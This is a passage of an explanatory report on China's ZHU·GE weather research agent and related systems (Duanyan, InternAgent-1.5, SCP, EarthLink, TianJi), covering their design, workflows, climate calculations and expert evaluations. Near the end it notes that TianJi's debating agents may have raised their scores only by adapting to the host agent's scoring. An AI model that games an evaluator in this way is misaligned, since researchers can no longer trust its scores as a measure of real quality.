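The CMA is building channels for exchanging data with other countries. A node in Shanghai opened in October 2026 and supplies authorized users with global analyses of current weather and the city's regional forecasts. It also processes foreign data for Chinese companies and research institutes. In September the CMA began work on an exchange center in Hengqin, next to Macao, which is planned to take three years to build, according to Xinhua's *我国首个地球系统数据国际交换中心启动建设* (2026). Foreign teams can already get Chinese radar images, satellite data and reanalysis if they join the CMA's demonstration program for forecasting models. An international version of ZHU·GE could start with the public data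 and the data the CMA already exports, and leave out the petabyte that requires authorization.

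## What is known about the research agent it is built on?

The launch reports name the agent underneath ZHU·GE as Duanyan·Lingtai but give almost no other details about it. Shanghai AI Laboratory does not seem to have published a description of it either. The laboratory has presented a platform with a similar name, Intern-Duanyan, and its researchers have written papers on a research agent called InternAgent-1.5 and on a protocol that connects agents to tools. These show how the laboratory builds such systems, but no launch report states that ZHU·GE uses any of their designs.

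### Lingtai and the Duanyan platform

The laboratory launched Intern-Duanyan (书生·端砚) on 17 July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, four months before ZHU·GE. Fu Xujun, who heads the laboratory's research products department, described it as an upgrade of the "Intern" discovery platform of July 2025, according to 第一财经's *上海人工智能实验室发布新一代科学发现平台* (2026). Duanyan connects scientific AI models, analysis tools, experimental data and automated laboratory equipment. The laboratory wants it to cover research from hypothesis to experimental test.

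The shared name is the main evidence that Lingtai belongs to this platform. A *duanyan* is a prized kind of inkstone from Guangdong province, and one laboratory would be unlikely to give that name to two unrelated research products in the same year. Earth science and weather were also among the six fields in which scientists were already using Duanyan in July, according to 证券时报's *上海AI实验室发布“书生·端砚”科学发现平台* (2026). Lingtai is therefore most likely the agent that does the work inside Duanyan, or a version of it. The other half of the name, Lingtai, is less helpful as evidence. It was the name of the imperial observatory in Luoyang during the Han dynasty, but it is also an old literary term for the mind, so it would suit an agent for any science.

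Together with Duanyan, the laboratory released a scientific model, Intern-S2-Preview, and an agent system, Agents-A1, according to 央广网's *周伯文WAIC主旨演讲* (2026). The model's paper, on Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Intern Large Models* page, describes it as a "scientific agentic foundation model," meaning a general model for science that developers can build agents on. ZHU·GE may use the model, the agent system, or both. But the laboratory called the model a preview in July and could easily have replaced it by November.

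The laboratory opened Duanyan to invited testers at launch and planned to open it to scientists worldwide a month later. If it kept to that schedule, Duanyan had been open to them for about three months when ZHU·GE appeared.

### The announced design

An ordinary language model stores its knowledge and its ability to reason in the same weights, so developers have to retrain some of those weights to add new findings, which may damage other abilities. Duanyan's Mobius architecture separates the two, 央广网 reports. The whole model shares one store of knowledge and calls on reasoning modules when it needs them. The laboratory expects the separation to let the model's specialist abilities keep growing.

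央广网 describes Mobius in a single sentence, which fits at least two designs. The knowledge store could be a database outside the neural network, which developers can update without training. It could also be a set of weights inside the network, and adding knowledge would then still require training. An external database would be more useful for weather research. If the CMA corrected the record of a station that had moved, the agent could use the correction the same day, and a researcher could look up the correction's source.

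The laboratory puts more emphasis on a loop between computation and physical experiments, which biologists call dry and wet experiments. 新智元's *AI Coding成功率88%，科研仅3%？* (2026) describes a cycle in which a model proposes hypotheses, agents screen them by simulation, automated equipment tests the most promising ones, and the measurements go back to the model. The cycle is meant to relieve a bottleneck in testing, since an AI system may propose over a hundred new material formulas in a day, more than a laboratory can test by hand in a year. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen (周伯文), thinks slow and scarce feedback also explains why AI has improved less at research than at coding.

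Weather research has few wet-lab experiments, because researchers cannot, for example, rerun last summer's monsoon with a cooler ocean. An agent has to rely on simulations, records it has not used yet or future weather. 证券时报 reports that Duanyan has completed the loop in fields such as proteins and materials. ZHU·GE can probably use this feature, which the laboratory advertises most, less than Duanyan's other features. Work on forecasting models is an exception, because new measurements are available every day to check them against.

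According to 央广网, Duanyan has three safeguards: it records every step, has several agents check the results, and keeps computation local where possible. The record lets another scientist trace a wrong number back to the line of code that produced it. Cross-checking helps less if the agents share a language model. If three agents each miss a certain mistake 20% of the time, all three would miss it in 0.8% of cases (0.2³) if their errors were independent, but could all miss it almost 20% of the time if they were copies of the same model with the same gap in their knowledge.

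Local computation would matter for the CMA's restricted data, but the laboratory describes the computation as "local first," which leaves room for exceptions. If the language model runs in a remote data center, every table the agent passes to it is sent off-site.

Duanyan also keeps records of failed experiments, which researchers usually throw away. 新智元 reports that it archives their settings, code, logs and data along with those of successful experiments, so that other teams can search and reuse them. In a September speech, *“AGI4S六问”之再思考，人工智能与科学发现，双轮驱动新范式变革*, 周 (2026) calls the underlying idea "environment as data." The platform records each task's conditions, actions, results and corrections, and the laboratory wants its models to learn from them.

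Such a record would be valuable in climate research, where an agent can try one patch of ocean after another until one happens to match the rainfall. If each test has a 5% chance of showing a link that isn't there, the chance that at least one of 20 independent tests will show one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A reader who sees only the successful test can't allow for this. But sharing records conflicts with keeping them confidential, so a group that keeps its data local will have to decide how many of its failures to share.

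### Results from proteins and chemistry

The most concrete result for Duanyan comes from protein engineering. In directed evolution, researchers change some of a protein's amino acids, measure how well the variants work, keep the best and change it again. Each position has 19 alternatives, so a protein of 300 amino acids has 5,700 variants with one change and about 16 million with two. A laboratory can test only a tiny share of them, so a model that predicts which ones to test can save a lot of work.

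Zhang Shuyi's group at Tsinghua University used the platform to find a new combination of mutations in two rounds. According to 央广网, the new variant worked 77% better than the best variant previously reported in *Nature* and 50 times better than the natural protein. If both figures refer to the same property, the earlier variant was already about 28 times better than the natural protein (50 / 1.77).

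The key mutations were in a region that scientists had considered non-functional. Protein engineers have long found useful mutations far from a protein's functional site, though they struggle to predict them, so 央广网 seems to overstate the result when it takes it as a sign that AI can go beyond human understanding. Its report does not name the protein or the property that improved. It also does not compare the platform with another method given the same two rounds, so the platform's own contribution is hard to estimate.

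新智元 also reports that Duanyan cut a round of protein work from several days to minutes and more than tripled the share of designs that passed verification. The shorter time presumably covers only the computation, since producing a protein to measure takes at least hours.

周 gives a second example from electrosynthesis, which uses electricity to drive chemical reactions. A Wuhan University institute had nearly 2 million possible combinations of process conditions, and testing them all at 100 experiments a day would take about 55 years. Duanyan helped select the conditions and an automated laboratory tested them. According to the speech, this shortened development from 5–10 years to 1–2. The 5–10 year figure must be an estimate, because nobody ran the project without these tools for comparison.

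This case is closer to ZHU·GE's work than the protein case is. A numerical weather model has many settings for processes too small for its grid, such as how quickly cloud droplets turn into rain. Researchers tune these settings by running the model repeatedly, and an agent that chose the next settings well would need fewer runs.

### How InternAgent-1.5 works

*InternAgent-1.5* (2026), a paper by the laboratory's InternScience team, gives the technical detail missing from the news reports on Duanyan. The system has three parts. Generation produces hypotheses and plans, Verification tests them, and Evolution stores the lessons for the next cycle.

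Downscaling, one of the team's own tasks, is a good example. A coarse dataset gives a single temperature for a large grid cell, and downscaling estimates the temperatures at many points inside it. The steps below are the team's, but the ideas and scores are invented.

Generation starts with a literature search in a knowledge graph, a network of papers, methods, datasets and research problems with labeled links such as "cites." A climate scientist looking for downscaling methods might never come across a paper on sharpening medical images, but both subjects could link to the same neural network method in the graph, and the search could follow those links from one to the other. The system also looks for texts with a similar meaning that aren't linked in the graph, then ranks all the results.

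It writes its plan as another graph. Each node is a subtask with a type (search, solve or answer), a description, a current state and, once an agent has finished it, a result. The links show which subtasks depend on which. One agent might have to find an elevation map before it can calculate how much cooler the mountains are, while another looks up earlier methods. The planner adds subtasks as results come in. If the elevation map had gaps in Tibet, for instance, the planner could add a search for a better one.

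Verification then looks for the best solution. Each candidate s is a complete proposal, including the code and settings, and the goal is to find

s* = argmax h(T, s)

Here h is the score of candidate s on task T, and s* is the candidate with the highest score. For downscaling, h could be the negative of the average error, so that a smaller error gives a higher score.

The system can't try every possible program. It uses a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from programs that play Go. The search picks an earlier candidate, makes a new version of it, runs the new version to get a score, and uses that score to update the ratings of all its ancestors. If it always picked the best candidate so far, it would neglect ideas that need a few attempts to work. A common rule is to pick the branch with the highest value of

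average score + c × √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of trials so far, n is the number in that branch, and c is a constant. Suppose a branch that uses elevation averages 0.70 after ten trials, and a neural network branch averages 0.62 after two. With c = 0.2, their values are 0.80 and 0.84. The search therefore tries the neural network next, because two trials are too few to rule it out.

In an ordinary search tree, a discovery in one branch does not help the others. InternAgent-1.5 adds connections between branches, which give it four ways to make a new candidate:

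- adjust the parent, for example by fixing an error or changing a setting
- use the history of the parent's branch to avoid repeating failures
- borrow a feature from a better candidate elsewhere when a branch stops improving
- combine parts of several of the best candidates

In the example, a combination might be a neural network that takes elevation as an input.

If h is the average error over all of China, a candidate can win without any improvement in the mountain valleys, where people most need the detail. Part of the winner's lead may also be due to luck, as with the best of fifty corrections in the Sichuan example.

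Evolution keeps three kinds of memory. The strategy memory holds plans from earlier projects and the reasons they worked or failed. For each attempt in the current project, the experiment memory records the method, the measured results and a judgment on whether they were an improvement. When the system refines a hypothesis, it retrieves the most similar attempts and adds them to the language model's input. The long-term memory holds a map of the ideas the system has explored and general lessons it has drawn from comparing pairs of methods and their results.

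The system uses this map to give each new research objective c a novelty score:

novelty(c) = 1 − (highest similarity between c and any earlier idea)

An objective scores 0.1 if its similarity to the closest earlier idea is 0.9, and 0.65 if that similarity is 0.35. The comparison covers only ideas that the system has already explored, so climate researchers may have already tried and rejected an objective that scores highly.

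The team reports leading scores on several general tests of scientific reasoning. Version 1.0 could improve a program only after people had merged it into a single file. Version 1.5 works directly on the original code, which may matter more to a weather service than the test scores. An agent would need this ability to work on a model like CAS-ESM2.0, which has 4 million lines of code, but the programs in the team's tests are far smaller.

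### Two Earth science tasks

The InternScience team gave the system two Earth science tasks. In the first, it must compare surface air temperatures from 20 global climate models with ERA5 for 1970–2010 and identify warming trends and regional errors without help. The simulations come from CMIP6, an international project in which research centers run the same experiments with their own models.

The regional errors are average differences from ERA5, which are simple to calculate. Trends are harder to judge, because a simulation's individual years and its warm and cool decades need not match the real ones. An agent that reported every difference as a model error would be wrong, even if its arithmetic were correct.

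The other task is downscaling. The system must turn temperature maps of China from an older reanalysis, with a grid spacing of 2°, into maps at ERA5's spacing of 0.25°, so each coarse cell becomes 64 smaller ones. The team asks whether the system can design a deep learning method that beats two standard methods, kriging and bias-corrected spatial disaggregation. Kriging estimates each point from a weighted average of nearby values. Bias-corrected spatial disaggregation removes systematic errors from the coarse data and then adds local detail.

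Kriging from the coarse values alone cannot resolve a valley that lies entirely within one cell, but a neural network can learn from past ERA5 maps that the valley is usually warmer than the ridges around it. Beating kriging would therefore show that the agent can build a working method, but not that it can match a specialist in downscaling. The target is also a reanalysis, so thermometer readings from the valleys would be a stricter test.

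The team reports that InternAgent-1.5 carried out complete experiments and produced scientific findings in the Earth, life and physical sciences. Climate scientists would still have to judge whether the findings are new to their field.

### How an agent finds and calls tools

InternAgent-1.5 reaches remote data and laboratory equipment through the Science Context Protocol (SCP), an open-source standard from the same laboratory. *SCP* (Jiang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) describes the protocol as an extension of the Model Context Protocol, a general standard for connecting language models to tools. SCP adds a permanent record of each experiment, central coordination, multi-step workflows and control of physical instruments.

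The protocol has three components. A Server manages the tools and data at one site, such as a data center or laboratory. A Client is the program that a researcher or an AI system uses. The Hub connects the two and coordinates the work.

Suppose, in an invented example, that a scientist wants to know how much irrigation cools summers on the North China Plain. The temperature records are in Beijing, a university has the map of irrigated land, and a regional climate model runs on a supercomputer somewhere else. The request would go through these steps:

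1. Before the scientist asks anything, each Server registers its tools with the Hub. The entry for the climate model describes what it does, which settings it accepts, what side effects it has and what security rules apply.
2. The scientist logs in through a Client, which shows only the tools and data she may use, and types her question. The Hub opens an experiment with a permanent identification number.
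3. AI models in the Hub turn the question into several possible plans. One might use only temperature records, and another might run the climate model twice, with and without irrigation.
4. The Hub checks whether the tools and data are available, whether the scientist has permission and whether the budget is sufficient. It ranks the workable plans and shows her rough estimates of time, cost and risk.
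5. She chooses a plan, and the Hub writes it out as a task graph. This file lists every operation with its tool, inputs, expected outputs and the earlier operations it depends on.
6. The Hub sends each operation to the right Server in order and checks the results that come back. If something goes wrong, it can issue a warning, pause or stop the later steps, or sometimes undo earlier ones.
7. The Hub stores the plan and the logs, so that another researcher can repeat the experiment or compare it with a later one.

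The automatic checks cover data format and basic plausibility. They could catch a July temperature of 300 °C, which would probably mean that a program had read kelvins as degrees Celsius. They would not detect that the weather service had moved a station from an irrigated field to a town, even though the move could hide the cooling the scientist was looking for.

Her judgment is useful in choosing between plans because little work is wasted if she rejects a poor one before the simulations start. SCP can also let an AI system choose instead, and researchers who want more control can put the workflow together by hand.

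SCP is plausibly part of ZHU·GE. Jiang and colleagues say developers can submit their own Servers through Intern-Discovery, probably the July 2025 platform that the laboratory later upgraded to Duanyan. Their collection had more than 1,600 tools at the time, compared with ZHU·GE's 5,000, but these totals don't show how many tools the two share. The protocol would suit the CMA because institutions can run it locally. The CMA could operate its own Hub and decide which users see which data.

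### Adapting the agent to weather research

The developers reworked the agent's "research framework" for ZHU·GE, as 高 reported, but do not seem to have published details. The phrase could mean anything from new written instructions to a different way of planning and testing. If Lingtai resembles the laboratory's other systems, two changes would be hard to avoid.

A search like the one in InternAgent-1.5 could take months if each test were a climate simulation. Suppose it tests 500 candidates, ten at a time. The search takes about four days if each test takes two hours, but 150 days if each test is a climate simulation that takes three days. An agent for climate research would have to screen most candidates with something faster, such as an AI model that imitates the numerical one, and run full simulations only for the best few.

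The other concerns what counts as success. In a protein experiment, the agent can try to improve a measured result, but no such measurement shows whether it has correctly explained a drought. If it looked for the highest correlation, it would find one whether or not it had found the cause. The framework would therefore need instructions on which comparisons count as evidence. The developers may have borrowed some of these instructions from EarthLink, an earlier agent made for climate research.

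## How does an agent turn a climate question into an analysis?

EarthLink's developers have published enough of the agent's plans and results for a reader to follow one climate question from request to answer. Guo, Wang and colleagues first described the agent in *EarthLink* (July 2025). The two lead authors and both corresponding authors work at Shanghai AI Laboratory. Another author, Yaqiang Wang of the CMA's research academy, is probably the Wang Yaqiang who leads Fengyuan. Both of ZHU·GE's main developers therefore seem to have had people who knew EarthLink. But 高 does not mention EarthLink among ZHU·GE's foundations, so the two may not share a design.

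They probably don't share a language model. The July 2025 version of EarthLink ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and *A Self-Evolving AI Agent System Accelerating the Understanding of Climate Change* describes a later version that runs on GPT-5. The CMA is unlikely to send its restricted data to an American company's model.

### The question: how sensitive is the climate?

One of EarthLink's test questions is about equilibrium climate sensitivity, the long-term rise in global average temperature after carbon dioxide doubles. A simulated climate can take thousands of years to finish warming because the deep ocean heats up slowly. Researchers therefore estimate the final warming from a shorter run, typically 150 years, in which they quadruple the carbon dioxide at the start to get a clear signal.

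At first the planet takes in more energy than it gives off. As it warms, it radiates more heat to space and the imbalance shrinks, roughly according to

N = F − λΔT

N is the energy imbalance, and F is the forcing, the imbalance that the extra carbon dioxide causes before any warming. Both are in watts per square meter. ΔT is the warming in kelvins (K), and λ is the feedback strength, the amount by which the imbalance shrinks for each kelvin of warming.

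As an invented example, let F be 7.4 and λ be 1.0. The imbalance is 5.4 after 2 K of warming, 3.4 after 4 K and 1.4 after 6 K. On a graph of N against ΔT, these points lie on a falling line that reaches zero at 7.4 K, where the warming would stop. Quadrupling is two doublings, and each doubling adds about the same forcing, so the estimated warming for one doubling is half of 7.4 K, or 3.7 K. Climate scientists call this the Gregory method. It works even if the simulation ends at 6 K, because the line can be extended to zero.

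The calculation takes one line of code. Most of an agent's work is extracting the right N and ΔT from terabytes of files.

### Planning the study

In its request to EarthLink, the team named 22 climate models and asked for a graph of each model's regression equation, a ranking, an average and a chart of the distribution. A regression is a line fitted to data, so the request already pointed to the Gregory method. The project's public code page, OpenEarthLab's *EarthLink*, advises users to be this specific and to state the datasets, period, statistics and chart types they want. A climate scientist can easily do that, but someone from another field, who might need the agent more, may not know what to ask for.

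Guo and colleagues also tried the question without this hint, by telling the July version not to use regression. The agent took the warming near the end of the run and scaled it down. In the invented example, a run that has reached 6 K would give 3.0 K this way, which is too low because the planet is still warming. The team found the result less accurate than regression but saw in it "a physical intuition like humans." That seems generous, because by their account the agent assumed that forcing grows in proportion to the concentration of carbon dioxide. Forcing actually grows with the logarithm of the concentration, which is why the warming is halved.

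After screening out requests that have nothing to do with Earth science, EarthLink looks for earlier plans that might help. An embedding model, which is an AI model that turns a text into a long list of numbers, converts the request into such a list, u. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system compares u with the list v for each stored request by calculating

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

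The similarity score is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 if they are unrelated. EarthLink uses at most three matches and ignores any that score 0.5 or less. Plans with similar wording can still use different methods. For example, the "transient climate response" is also a measure of warming from doubled carbon dioxide, but researchers calculate it from a different simulation, in which the gas increases by 1% a year. A search for one measure could easily return a plan for the other.

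The agent can also search the web, and users can upload papers for it to consult. It checks its ideas against an index of the variables and years in each available dataset. According to *A Self-Evolving AI Agent System Accelerating the Understanding of Climate Change*, EarthLink now has more than 5 petabytes of data and over 500 analytical tools. The July version had 1.5 petabytes. Most of the data come from CMIP6, the international project whose simulations InternAgent-1.5 also used.

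EarthLink then writes five plans in parallel, and another agent combines the best parts into one. The team's example is a task on two types of El Niño, one centered in the eastern Pacific and the other in the central Pacific. The first plan used a sensible threshold of 0.5 °C to tell the types apart but did not remove the long-term warming trend from the ocean data. The second removed the trend and defined an El Niño event more strictly, but its threshold for telling the types apart was too low, at a difference of 0.1 °C. The final plan combined the first plan's threshold with the second plan's trend removal and event definition. This method works well when at least one plan includes a step that the others miss, but five plans from the same language model may all miss it.

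For climate sensitivity, the final plan contained these steps:

1. For each model, find the simulation with quadrupled carbon dioxide and the control run, in which the gas stays at its preindustrial level.
2. Load the air temperature near the ground and the net energy flow at the top of the atmosphere. If a model lacks the second, calculate it as incoming sunlight minus reflected sunlight minus outgoing heat radiation.
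3. Average both quantities over the globe, weighting each grid cell by its area.
4. Turn monthly values into annual ones, allowing for the length of each month in the model's own calendar. Some models have a year of 360 days.
5. Subtract the control run's averages to get ΔT and N for each year.
6. Fit the line, read off F and λ, and calculate the sensitivity as F / (2λ).
7. Flag any model whose line rises instead of falling.

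A graduate student could work from this plan. In OpenEarthLab, users can replace the plan with their own or restart a run from the planning stage, so they can correct a bad method before the agent writes any code.

### Writing and repairing the code

One agent first writes a "recipe" for ESMValTool, an open-source program that climate scientists use to load and compare model output. The recipe specifies which files to read and how to convert them to a common grid and units. Another agent writes the analysis scripts. It searches a library of scripts that experts have checked, again by similarity of meaning, and uses the closest matches as templates.

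Language models choose their words partly at random, and developers can adjust how random the choice is. The EarthLink team uses a low setting, 0.3, for the coding agent so that it writes similar code each time. The planning agent uses the default setting, 1.0, so that its five plans differ.

If a script crashes, the coding agent reads the error message and tries again. It gets up to 30 rounds, then a second attempt from scratch, and the task counts as failed only if both attempts fail. The agent sees error messages from only the last five rounds, which keeps its input short but could let it repeat older mistakes. Any script that runs for more than an hour goes back to the agent with instructions to make it faster.

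The developers worry more about "silent failures" than crashes, which are the easiest errors to deal with because the computer reports them. In a silent failure, a script runs to the end but saves an empty file or a table full of missing values. A checking agent inspects the output for such problems and can send it back up to ten times. An image agent then reviews the charts for up to five rounds. In one case it noticed that a colored table of model errors had no color scale, so readers couldn't tell which colors meant small errors. The coding agent added a scale and a title explaining that green was better and magenta worse.

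### Reading the charts

Once the charts are ready, a language model that can interpret images describes each one, and a final agent combines the descriptions into a report. For climate sensitivity, the report in *A Self-Evolving AI Agent System Accelerating the Understanding of Climate Change* gave an average of 3.82 K for the 22 models, with a standard deviation of 1.05 K. The estimates ranged from 1.90 K for the Russian model INM-CM5-0 to 5.65 K for the Chinese model CIESM. The agent correctly explained that the models' estimates differ mainly because their feedback strengths vary, while their forcings are fairly similar.

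It also noticed that many of the lines were not straight. The slope was often steeper in the first 20 years than later, so a fit to the early years alone would give a lower sensitivity. Climate scientists call this the pattern effect. As the slower-warming parts of the ocean catch up with the rest, clouds change and the feedback weakens. The user had not asked about this, but it was useful to point out.

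The report lists the fitted F and λ for eight of the models, but for four of them F / (2λ) differs by more than 10% from the sensitivity in the agent's own ranking. For the Japanese model MIROC6, the values 5.27 and 1.46 give 1.80 K, but the ranking has 2.57 K. The ranking is probably right, since other published estimates for MIROC6 are close to 2.6 K. The agent took the coefficients from the labels on the graphs, where each model has three fitted lines, and it may have misread a label or picked the wrong line. Passing numbers between agents as pictures makes this kind of mistake more likely, and a short script that repeated the division could have caught it.

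A task on ocean heat went wrong more visibly. EarthLink had to compare how much heat the ocean gained between 1970–1990 and 1991–2010 in six climate models and an observational dataset. Its chart for the top 2,000 meters showed zero for the observations and several models, and some other values had the wrong sign. In its final report, EarthLink called these results physically not credible and warned, "Do not use this figure for inference." The warning was honest, but the chart had passed both sets of checks, and EarthLink recommended recalculating it without doing so.

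The same report contains a smaller error in the figures for the top 300 meters. It gives the average of the six models as 69.5 zettajoules, 40% more than observed, but the six individual values average 61.6, which is 24% more. The figures for the top 700 meters agree, so the method was probably sound and the error was in one chart or in reading it. The agent recognized that a chart full of zeros was broken, but it probably missed this error because 69.5 is a plausible number.

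EarthLink can also discuss what a changing climate means for farming, energy or insurance. A "chair" agent creates ten specialists, such as an agronomist and an environmental scientist, has each write an assessment, and summarizes where they disagree. It can also score the overall outlook from −1 (bad) to 1 (good). The specialists are all the same language model with different instructions, and the team treats the score only as a rough overview. The quantitative climate results deserve much more trust than these discussions.

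### Learning from users

EarthLink, which its team calls "self-evolving," expands its library without changing the language model. When experts approve a plan or script, the system can store it and offer it as a template for similar requests. For example, if a scientist corrects the way EarthLink defines an El Niño event, the next user may get the corrected definition from the start.

A mistake that an expert overlooks can spread in the same way. Guo and colleagues say in one place that the system feeds back every successful task, but in another that experts validate the output first. The difference matters a great deal if "successful" only means that the code ran. The later version describes its stored plans as verified and its scripts as vetted by experts, which is the safer rule.

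### Mistakes that leave a plausible graph

Guo and colleagues warn of "plausibly wrong" outputs, which come from code that runs without error but gives a scientifically incorrect result. In the climate sensitivity example, a small mistake is enough to produce one. All the numbers in this table are invented, and the correct answer is 3.7 K.

| Mistake | Fitted line | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
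| None | N = 7.4 − 1.0ΔT | 3.7 K |
| Temperature averaged without area weights | N = 7.4 − 0.85ΔT | 4.4 K |
| Wrong sign for reflected sunlight | N = 7.4 − 2.0ΔT | 1.9 K |
| Drift left in the data | N = 7.2 − 0.91ΔT | 4.0 K |

Without area weights, the regions poleward of 60° make up a third of the average, although they cover only about 13% of the Earth. If they warm twice as much as the rest of the planet, an unweighted average overstates global warming by about 18%. This raises the estimated sensitivity by the same proportion without making the line any less straight.

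The standard method of subtracting a control run helps to hide the sign error. In round numbers, the Earth receives 340 watts per square meter of sunlight, reflects 100 and radiates 240 as heat, so the balance is zero. Code that adds the reflected sunlight instead of subtracting it gives 200, which any climate scientist would spot. But the control run contains the same error, so the subtraction removes the 200.

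Only the changes remain. Suppose each kelvin of warming increases outgoing heat by 1.5 watts and, by melting snow and ice, reduces reflected sunlight by 0.5. The correct feedback is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0, but the faulty code calculates 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.0. The graph still slopes downward, so the code passes the slope check, and the resulting 1.9 K matches the value for a real model, INM-CM5-0. Another check in EarthLink's plan would help. If a model supplies the net energy flow as well as its three parts, the agent should calculate the net from the parts and compare it with the supplied value.

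Reversing the sign of the whole imbalance is less harmful because F and λ both change sign, so the formula still gives 3.7 K. The line also rises instead of falling, which reveals the mistake.

Drift is a slow change that isn't caused by carbon dioxide. A control run should have a steady climate, but its deep ocean often starts slightly out of balance. The run with quadrupled carbon dioxide branches off from the control, so it starts with the same imbalance. If both runs drift warmer by 0.4 K over 150 years, the point that should be at 6.0 K appears at 6.4 K. The table gives the line through that point and an early one at 2 K.

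EarthLink's plan mentions drift, but its remedy looks inadequate. It removes any significant trend from the control run, calculates the control's average for each calendar month, and subtracts those 12 averages from the quadrupled run. Removing the trend barely changes the averages, so subtracting them leaves the drift in the quadrupled run. The agent should instead subtract the control's trend line, year by year. The team calls this plan "scientifically rigorous," but a reviewer who checked only whether it mentioned drift would miss this problem.

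EarthLink's automatic checks for empty files and missing values would pass all three faulty results. A better test would run the code on an artificial simulation with a known sensitivity, extra warming at the poles and a drift. That takes a few minutes of computing, and the same test would work for every model.

### What the experts thought

The July 2025 evaluation had 36 tasks at four levels of difficulty:

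| Level | Type of task | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple statistics | 23 | Compare simulated and observed rainfall |
| 2 | Diagnosing mechanisms | 6 | Estimate climate sensitivity |
| 3 | Complex reasoning | 6 | Classify types of El Niño |
| 4 | Semi-open problem | 1 | Narrow the range of projected warming in Africa |

Guo and colleagues also defined a fifth level, in which an agent would find and solve a new problem by itself, but did not test it. The fourth level required the agent to use an emergent constraint, a method that relies on a relationship across climate models. For example, if models that warmed fastest in the past also tend to warm fastest in the future, researchers can use observed past warming to adjust the projections. In a similar exercise for individual cities, EarthLink worked out the formula from the literature, and its code closely matched scripts written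 by experts.

Climate scientists scored each task from 1 to 5 on the plan, the code and the presentation of results. The paper mentions five raters in one place and three per task in another, possibly because three of the five rated each task. EarthLink scored 4 or higher on 16 of the 36 tasks (44%), so at least seven of the 23 tasks at the easiest level scored below 4. It did best at planning, then coding, then presentation.

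The meaning of a 4 is also not entirely clear. The results section compares it to the work of a junior researcher, while the methods section calls anything above 4 "expert-level." No junior researchers did the same tasks, so the comparison rests on the raters' idea of what such a person would produce. A high average can also hide a serious fault. Under the scoring rules, a chart with obvious errors in its units or axis labels can still get 3 points, so a task that also got 5 for the plan and 5 for the code would average 4.3.

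An agent can also earn full marks for correctly carrying out a comparison that a specialist would have advised against. In one rainfall task, EarthLink ranked 21 climate models by how well they matched ERA5, as the user had asked. ERA5's rainfall comes largely from ECMWF's numerical model, so the ranking partly measures how much each climate model resembles that model. EarthLink's library includes a rainfall dataset based on satellites and gauges, which would have been a better reference.

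*A Self-Evolving AI Agent System Accelerating the Understanding of Climate Change* reports a larger evaluation of the later version, based on more than 900 expert scores, and finds it comparable to junior scientists in core tasks such as diagnosing model errors and projecting future climate. If the team kept the 36 tasks and three criteria, each task would have about eight scores per criterion, enough to even out the differences between strict and lenient raters. The July result of 16 out of 36 is a poor guide to what agents can do now because the language models behind it are several generations old.

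### From repeating studies to finding something new

The team also had the later version reproduce three published studies, including a 2023 paper in *Nature* on how global warming makes La Niña, the cold counterpart of El Niño, more likely to last for several years. Its results can be checked against known answers, but the papers may have been in GPT-5's training data, which would make the test weaker.

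New questions avoid this problem, and the team tried four. They covered polar sea ice and its links to the tropics, connections among the three tropical oceans, low clouds over the eastern Pacific, and the Atlantic Niño, a recurring warming of the equatorial Atlantic that affects rainfall in West Africa. For the Atlantic Niño, EarthLink had to find signs that appear well before the warming. It identified previously unrecognized drivers and proposed a physical mechanism that connects them. The team calls this the first time an AI has formulated and verified a new physical mechanism by itself.

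This is a much more impressive result than a correct regression, but it is also harder to check. The observational record contains at most a few dozen Atlantic Niños, and an agent with 5 petabytes of data can test many possible precursors against them. A precursor that also appears in many independent climate simulations is less likely to be a coincidence, but it could still be a side effect of something else that warms the Atlantic. Testing whether it is a cause would take a new simulation with the proposed driver switched off. EarthLink analyzes stored data, and its published workflow has no step for running a climate model.

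## Can an agent test the physical causes of weather?

ZHU·GE's stated uses include studying mechanisms, which usually requires experiments in a numerical model as well as stored data. Other teams' agents have begun to run such experiments.

### Correlation and cause

Suppose an agent finds a correlation of 0.45 between spring temperatures in the Indian Ocean and summer rain along the Yangtze. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. El Niño could produce this one by itself, because it warms the Indian Ocean and also shifts the winds that bring rain to China. If El Niño's strength has a correlation of 0.75 with the ocean temperature and 0.60 with the rain, and the ocean has no effect of its own, the expected correlation between ocean and rain is

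0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45

These numbers are invented. An agent can adjust for El Niño statistically, but only because climate scientists already know about it and measure it. The direction of influence can also be unclear, since wind and cloud change the temperature of the water below them.

A sensitivity experiment is a pair of simulations that differ in one factor. For the Yangtze question, a researcher could keep the Pacific at its average temperature in both simulations and make the Indian Ocean 1 °C warmer in one of them. Then

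effect of the ocean = rain in the warm run − rain in the normal run

El Niño can't explain the difference because neither run contains one. Real observations are harder to interpret. At the October forum, the climate modeler Zhou Tianjun pointed out that they mix human-caused change with the climate's natural variability, 孙 reported. Zhou works with very large sets of simulations. Averaging many runs cancels most of the natural variability and leaves the response to whatever the researchers changed.

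An AI forecasting model would run the same pair much faster, but it has learned only from past weather and may respond badly to conditions outside it. Pantiukhin and colleagues cite a comparison in which researchers warmed the sea surface uniformly in several AI models of the atmosphere, and the land cooled in some of them. A numerical model can also be wrong, but its physical equations still apply when the sea is warmer than any on record.

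### How TianJi runs an experiment

TianJi is a separate system from ZHU·GE. Researchers at Nanjing University of Information Science and Technology and China University of Petroleum described it in March 2026. Its agents operate the Weather Research and Forecasting model (WRF), a widely used numerical model for simulating storms over a limited region.

WRF is awkward to run. One program puts the terrain and global weather data onto the chosen grid, and another creates the starting state and the weather at the edges of the region. The main simulation can begin only after both have finished. The researcher sets options for each stage in text files, and a mismatch between two files can stop the run.

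*TianJi* describes a system with one part for proposing hypotheses and another for testing them. In the first part, several "researcher" agents read the titles and abstracts of papers, propose explanations and criticize one another's proposals. A host agent scores each proposal on its scientific basis, reasonableness, novelty and effectiveness, and a chief scientist agent selects one. The team tried this on sudden turns in typhoon tracks, with three agents and six rounds of debate. One agent's score rose from a low of 33 to 38. The agents revised their proposals in response to the host's scores, so the rise may only mean that they adapted to the host's scoring.

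In the second part, a planning agent turns a hypothesis into a series of simulations and creates worker agents to prepare the data, start and run WRF, and analyze the output. The planner checks the results after each stage. The two hypotheses the team tested this way did not come from the debate, so the team has not yet reported a simulation that tests one of TianJi's own hypotheses.

### Dry soil and a squall line

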